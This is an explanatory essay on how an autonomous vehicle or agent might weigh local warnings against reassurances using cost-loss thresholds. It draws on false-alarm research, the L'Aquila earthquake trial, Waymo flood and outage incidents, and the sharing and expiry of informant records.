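The argument for treating warnings and reassurances differently has three premises:

1. If the vehicle heeds a false warning, it loses 10 units on the detour.
2. If it acts on a false reassurance, it loses 1,000 units, or more if someone is hurt.
3. The worse the result of wrongly acting on a statement, the more evidence an agent should require before acting on it.

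So the vehicle should require more evidence for "it will hold" than for "it will give way". When only the vehicle is at risk, the threshold means it should heed a warning that has more than a 1% chance of being right, but act on a reassurance only if that chance is more than 99%. The vehicle should therefore heed the farmer's warnings even though more than nine in ten of them are false.

This depends on the detour losing little. If it lost 600 units, the threshold would be 60%, and the vehicle would need more evidence to act on a warning than on a reassurance.

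Whether one statement changes the vehicle's choice also depends on its estimate beforehand. The ranges below assume the same farmer.

| Loss from a failure | Threshold | A warning changes the choice if the estimate was | A reassurance changes the choice if the estimate was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.22% to 1% | 1% to 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.1% | 0.1% to 0.8% |

### When heeding a warning is expensive

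The main objections are all that a false warning can do more harm than cause a detour. If the load is urgent medicine, the delay might raise the loss from the detour to 100 units. The threshold is then 10%, so one warning (8.4%) should not stop the vehicle, although two independent ones (29%) should. The rule still works in such cases, but only if the deployer counts the patient's loss as well as its own.

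Stopping can also harm people who have nothing to do with the trip. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes during the San Francisco storm of 18 November. It blocked one of the few passable lanes and made the traffic jam worse. Julia Daniel, who filmed it, told Waymo on social media that the car was in the shallowest of the flooded lanes. This was useful local information, but a message to the company's account was unlikely to reach the car in time. A vehicle that heeds a warning should also move out of other people's way.

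A malicious person can falsely warn that a bridge is out, but this is a weak objection to acting on warnings when the lie affects only one vehicle at one culvert. A false warning can make the vehicle lose 10 units and a false reassurance 1,000, so the possibility of lies is another reason to be stricter about reassurances. The objection is stronger when one lie sends 100 vehicles on the detour, because the deployer then loses 1,000 units, as much as if a vehicle had fallen into the stream.

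The deployer should then pay for an inspection. Suppose an employee can inspect the culvert for 200 units, and the warning has an 8.4% chance of being right. If the culvert is sound, all 100 vehicles can cross, so the expected loss falls from 1,000 units to 200 + 0.084 × 1,000 = 284. Inspections also expose people who repeatedly give false warnings.

Finally, whole districts may lose service. After the San Antonio accident, Waymo told FOX Weather that it was "limiting access to areas where flash flooding might occur". This is sensible during intense rain, but if a deployer keeps such limits for months, people who live near creeks lose a service that others keep. The deployer also gets no new evidence that the roads are passable. Residents who see that a warning ends their deliveries may not report the next hazard. The deployer can reduce these problems by counting residents' losses, inspecting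 the roads its vehicles avoid, and giving every closure an end date.

### False-alarm fatigue

False warnings may do more harm over time than each does alone. About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a study based on surveys of 4,162 residents of the Southeast. For a long time there was little evidence that people respond less after many false alarms, though it seems likely that they would.

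In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared parts of the country with different shares of false alarms and found that a higher share significantly increases deaths and injuries, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports. Other differences between regions could explain part of this result, but a finding from Joplin, Missouri, is consistent with it. After a tornado devastated the city in 2011, the National Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had made many residents "desensitized or complacent".

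A vehicle that applies Bayes' rule will keep heeding the farmer's warnings even if 11 of 12 turn out to be false, because its estimate already accounts for that many false alarms. But support staff at the deployer may tire of the alerts and start dismissing them, or an engineer who sees that 11 of 12 detours were unnecessary may tell the fleet to ignore farmers.

Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, model forecasts that only some people act on. Let w be the forecast probability above which a forecaster issues a warning, q the share of people who respond, and c the cost-loss ratio. If all forecast probabilities are equally common, the expected loss, as a share of the loss from one unprevented disaster, is

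J = ½ + qc(1 − w) − ½q(1 − w²).

The ½ is the loss if nobody takes precautions, the next term is what people spend on precautions, and the last is the damage those precautions prevent. If q is the same at every threshold, J is lowest when w = c, which is the vehicle's own rule. But if frequent warnings make people stop responding, a higher threshold can lower J. For example, if c is 10%, the forecaster warns at a threshold of 10%, and 60% of people respond, J is about 0.26. If raising the threshold to 30% raises the response to 90%, J falls to about 0.15.

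A deployer may therefore need two risk thresholds. The vehicle should still go round at a 1% risk, but alert support staff or other drivers only at a higher one. The alert should include its basis, such as "a farmer reports a weak edge, not yet checked". UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises that openness from agencies that issue warnings can reduce scepticism and help maintain trust.

### Official reassurance and local custom in L'Aquila

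Crispi (2018) writes in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* that people in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, used to leave their homes after a strong tremor because fathers had taught their sons that a stronger one might soon follow. An official reassured residents who had this custom.

Small tremors had been shaking the L'Aquila area since late 2008, with more than 100 in March 2009, and an amateur seismologist was alarming people with predictions based on radon gas. On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection agency announced that it foresaw no more tremors. A magnitude 4.1 tremor struck that afternoon. The national agency then called scientists to a meeting in L'Aquila the next evening. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) quotes the national agency's head, Guido Bertolaso, telling a regional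 politician before the meeting that "we want to reassure and calm people".

Before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy Bernardo De Bernardinis gave a television interview. The trial court, the Tribunale di L'Aquila, quotes him as saying that there was no danger and that scientists kept confirming that the situation was favourable, because the tremors were continuously releasing energy. He also suggested having a glass of local wine instead of worrying. At the meeting, the scientists agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that the tremors were unlikely to get stronger, but one added that a big earthquake would come sooner or later. A press conference followed, but the media broadcast the interview instead.

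Two tremors of about magnitude 4 struck at 22:48 on 5 April and 00:39 on 6 April. The prosecution later argued that people stayed indoors because they trusted the interview, which seemed right because neither tremor was stronger than the one on 30 March. At 03:32, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

In 2012 the trial court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and the Supreme Court upheld both decisions in 2015. Mauro Dolce, one of the scientists cleared, later wrote about acceptable risk with Di Bucci and Savadori.

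The trial concerned the reassurance's effect on the victims, not whether anyone could have predicted the earthquake. According to Crispi, the courts asked whether each victim had found the message reassuring, whether it had been decisive in keeping them indoors, and whether they would otherwise still have been outside at 03:32. The appeal court acquitted De Bernardinis over 16 deaths but not over 13 others, as Science on the Net reports. The criminal courts thus held that the reassurance had contributed to some of the 309 deaths.

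Civil courts have disagreed about who was responsible. One found that De Bernardinis's words had changed residents' habits, and ordered the state to pay compensation (L'Unione Sarda, *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*). In 2022, another held some victims 30% responsible for their own deaths because they had stayed indoors (L'Unione Sarda, *Earthquake in L'Aquila, the shock sentence*). This court put 40% of the blame on the builder and 15% on each of two ministries (ANSA, 2022).

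The threshold helps explain why the custom could be sensible even if the scientists were right that a large earthquake was unlikely. *Time-Dependent Risk Estimation and Cost-Benefit Analysis for Mitigation Actions* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2009) puts the chance that a moderate earthquake leads to one at least as large at 2% to 5%. The chance of a severe one is lower, often under 1% a day even when the danger is raised, according to *Decision support system for community earthquake drills* (Azarbakht and Douglas, 2022). Gulia et al. (2016) cite research finding that the extra risk during such tremors is too low to justify an evacuation.

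But evacuating a city is hugely disruptive, while the custom required only a night outdoors. A precaution that is 100 times less burdensome and protects people equally well is justified at a risk 100 times smaller. So officials could have been right not to evacuate L'Aquila, while residents were also right to go outside after a strong tremor.

An agent should therefore not drop an easy local precaution just because an official gives a general reassurance. Suppose workers on a building site always leave a trench when the pump stops, although the site office says the walls are sound. An agent working in the trench should leave too, and then ask the office whether it knows that the pump has stopped. De Bernardinis gave his interview before the tremors on 5 April, and the office may likewise have given its assurance before the pump stopped.

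Punishing people for false reassurances can also do harm. In Amato and colleagues' *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (2017), the jurist Domenico Notaro argues that officials will become excessively cautious if the law holds them responsible for dangers that science has not established. They might then issue many more false alarms. Similarly, if a deployer blames a farmer for a wrong reassurance, the farmer will probably give a warning every time.

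### When reports conflict

Suppose the farmer says the edge gives way and the operator says it is sound. If their reports are independent and each person has a 90% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, the warning multiplies the odds of failure by 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2) and the reassurance divides them by 8 (0.8 ÷ 0.1). Together they lower the risk from 2% to about 1.1%. This is still just above the threshold, so the vehicle should go round, but more information is especially valuable when the risk is this close to the threshold.

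When the operator and the farmer disagree, the vehicle should first look for the reason. The operator may have last seen the edge in summer, the two may be talking about different culverts, or the operator may be thinking of a car and the farmer of a loaded trailer. Once the vehicle knows the reason, it can often discard one report as irrelevant instead of averaging the two.

If an informant disagrees with a sensor, the vehicle should consider what each can observe. A depth sensor measures the current water depth better than a farmer can at a glance. But a camera image of a smooth surface does not refute a farmer who says the earth underneath has washed away. If both report on the same visible thing, the vehicle should check for mud on the lens and ask the farmer to point to it.

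If an informant disagrees with the map, the vehicle should check when someone last updated the map and what they were recording. It should not count the map's "open" label as another reassurance, because the vehicle's 2% estimate already takes the map into account.

The vehicle can also take a test step that it can undo, such as moving along the firm bank to photograph the edge from another angle, but it should not put a wheel on the edge. Suppose such photographs show cracks at 70% of edges that are about to fail and at 10% of sound ones. If they show no cracks at this edge, the risk falls from 1.1% to about 0.4%. That is low enough to cross if only the vehicle is at risk, but not if someone could be hurt.

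In software, an agent could rename a disputed database instead of deleting it, see which programs fail, and then restore the name. Any failures would be real, though temporary, so the agent should get approval first and choose a quiet hour.

Waiting makes sense if the water is falling or a better-informed person is on the way. If each hour of delay loses 3 units, a wait of more than about three hours is worse than the detour. The vehicle also needs somewhere to wait without blocking the road.

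Finally, the vehicle can refer the conflict to the deployer, who may have reports from other vehicles. But the deployer may be hardest to reach when many vehicles need help. Barmann quotes Edward Frazer, a passenger whose car pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half during the San Francisco storm. Frazer could no longer get through to support and suspected that too many people were calling.

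Requests for confirmation from Waymo's cars piled up during the power failure of December 2025. Afterwards, the company began giving its whole fleet information about regional outages so that the cars could act more decisively. This reduces requests, but some cars will still need help. Stanford CIS points out that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might therefore have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. When a vehicle refers a conflict to staff, the request should also state what the vehicle will do if nobody replies by a certain time, and that action should be reversible.

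### Recording, expiry and sharing

If the farmer agrees to it, the vehicle should record the answer in enough detail for others to judge whether it still applies. An entry for the culvert might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | "The downstream edge gives way after a good soaking" |
| Source | Informant 17, who saw it happen and uses the track weekly |
| Time | 12 October, 14:10 |
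| Conditions | After two days of rain, for a loaded vehicle |
| Expiry | After a repair, or on 31 March at the latest |
| What happened afterwards | Vehicle went round; nobody checked the edge |

The last field shows whether anyone has checked the warning. Without it, a hundred detours could look like a hundred confirmations.

Entries should expire based on events as well as dates. Suppose a reassurance lowers the risk to 0.25%, and each further wet day adds 0.25 percentage points. The risk reaches the 1% threshold after three wet days, so the reassurance should expire by then, but it could last for weeks in dry weather. Warnings can last longer because an outdated one usually causes only a detour. When a warning expires, the entry should change to "ask again" rather than "safe".

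Sharing entries means fewer questions for people on site, but it can make one person's word look like several people's. Suppose the farmer reassures one vehicle, which shares the answer with the fleet. A second vehicle reads it and adds its own entry saying that the culvert is sound. A third then finds two reassurances, treats them as independent, and puts the risk at 0.03%. That is below the 0.1% threshold for cases where someone could be hurt, so it crosses even in those cases. But there was only one reassurance, so the risk is 0.25%, and such a crossing loses 25 units on average. To prevent this, every copy should keep the original informant's code, and the fleet should count each informant's observation only once.

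Waymo's recalls show how widely a single fault can spread. According to NHTSA, every vehicle in the flood recall had the defect. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers another 3,871 units, many of them presumably the same cars. These were software faults, but an error in a shared record of what someone told a car could reach a whole fleet in the same way. A correction can spread just as quickly. Waymo restricted all the vehicles in the flood recall on the day of the accident.

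A deployer could share warnings immediately and let other vehicles take the detour while someone checks. It could hold back reassurances until a second independent informant or an inspector confirms them, at least where people could be hurt. When an entry turns out to be wrong, the deployer has to find and withdraw every entry and route change based on it. If it corrects only the original, the vehicles will keep relying on the copies.
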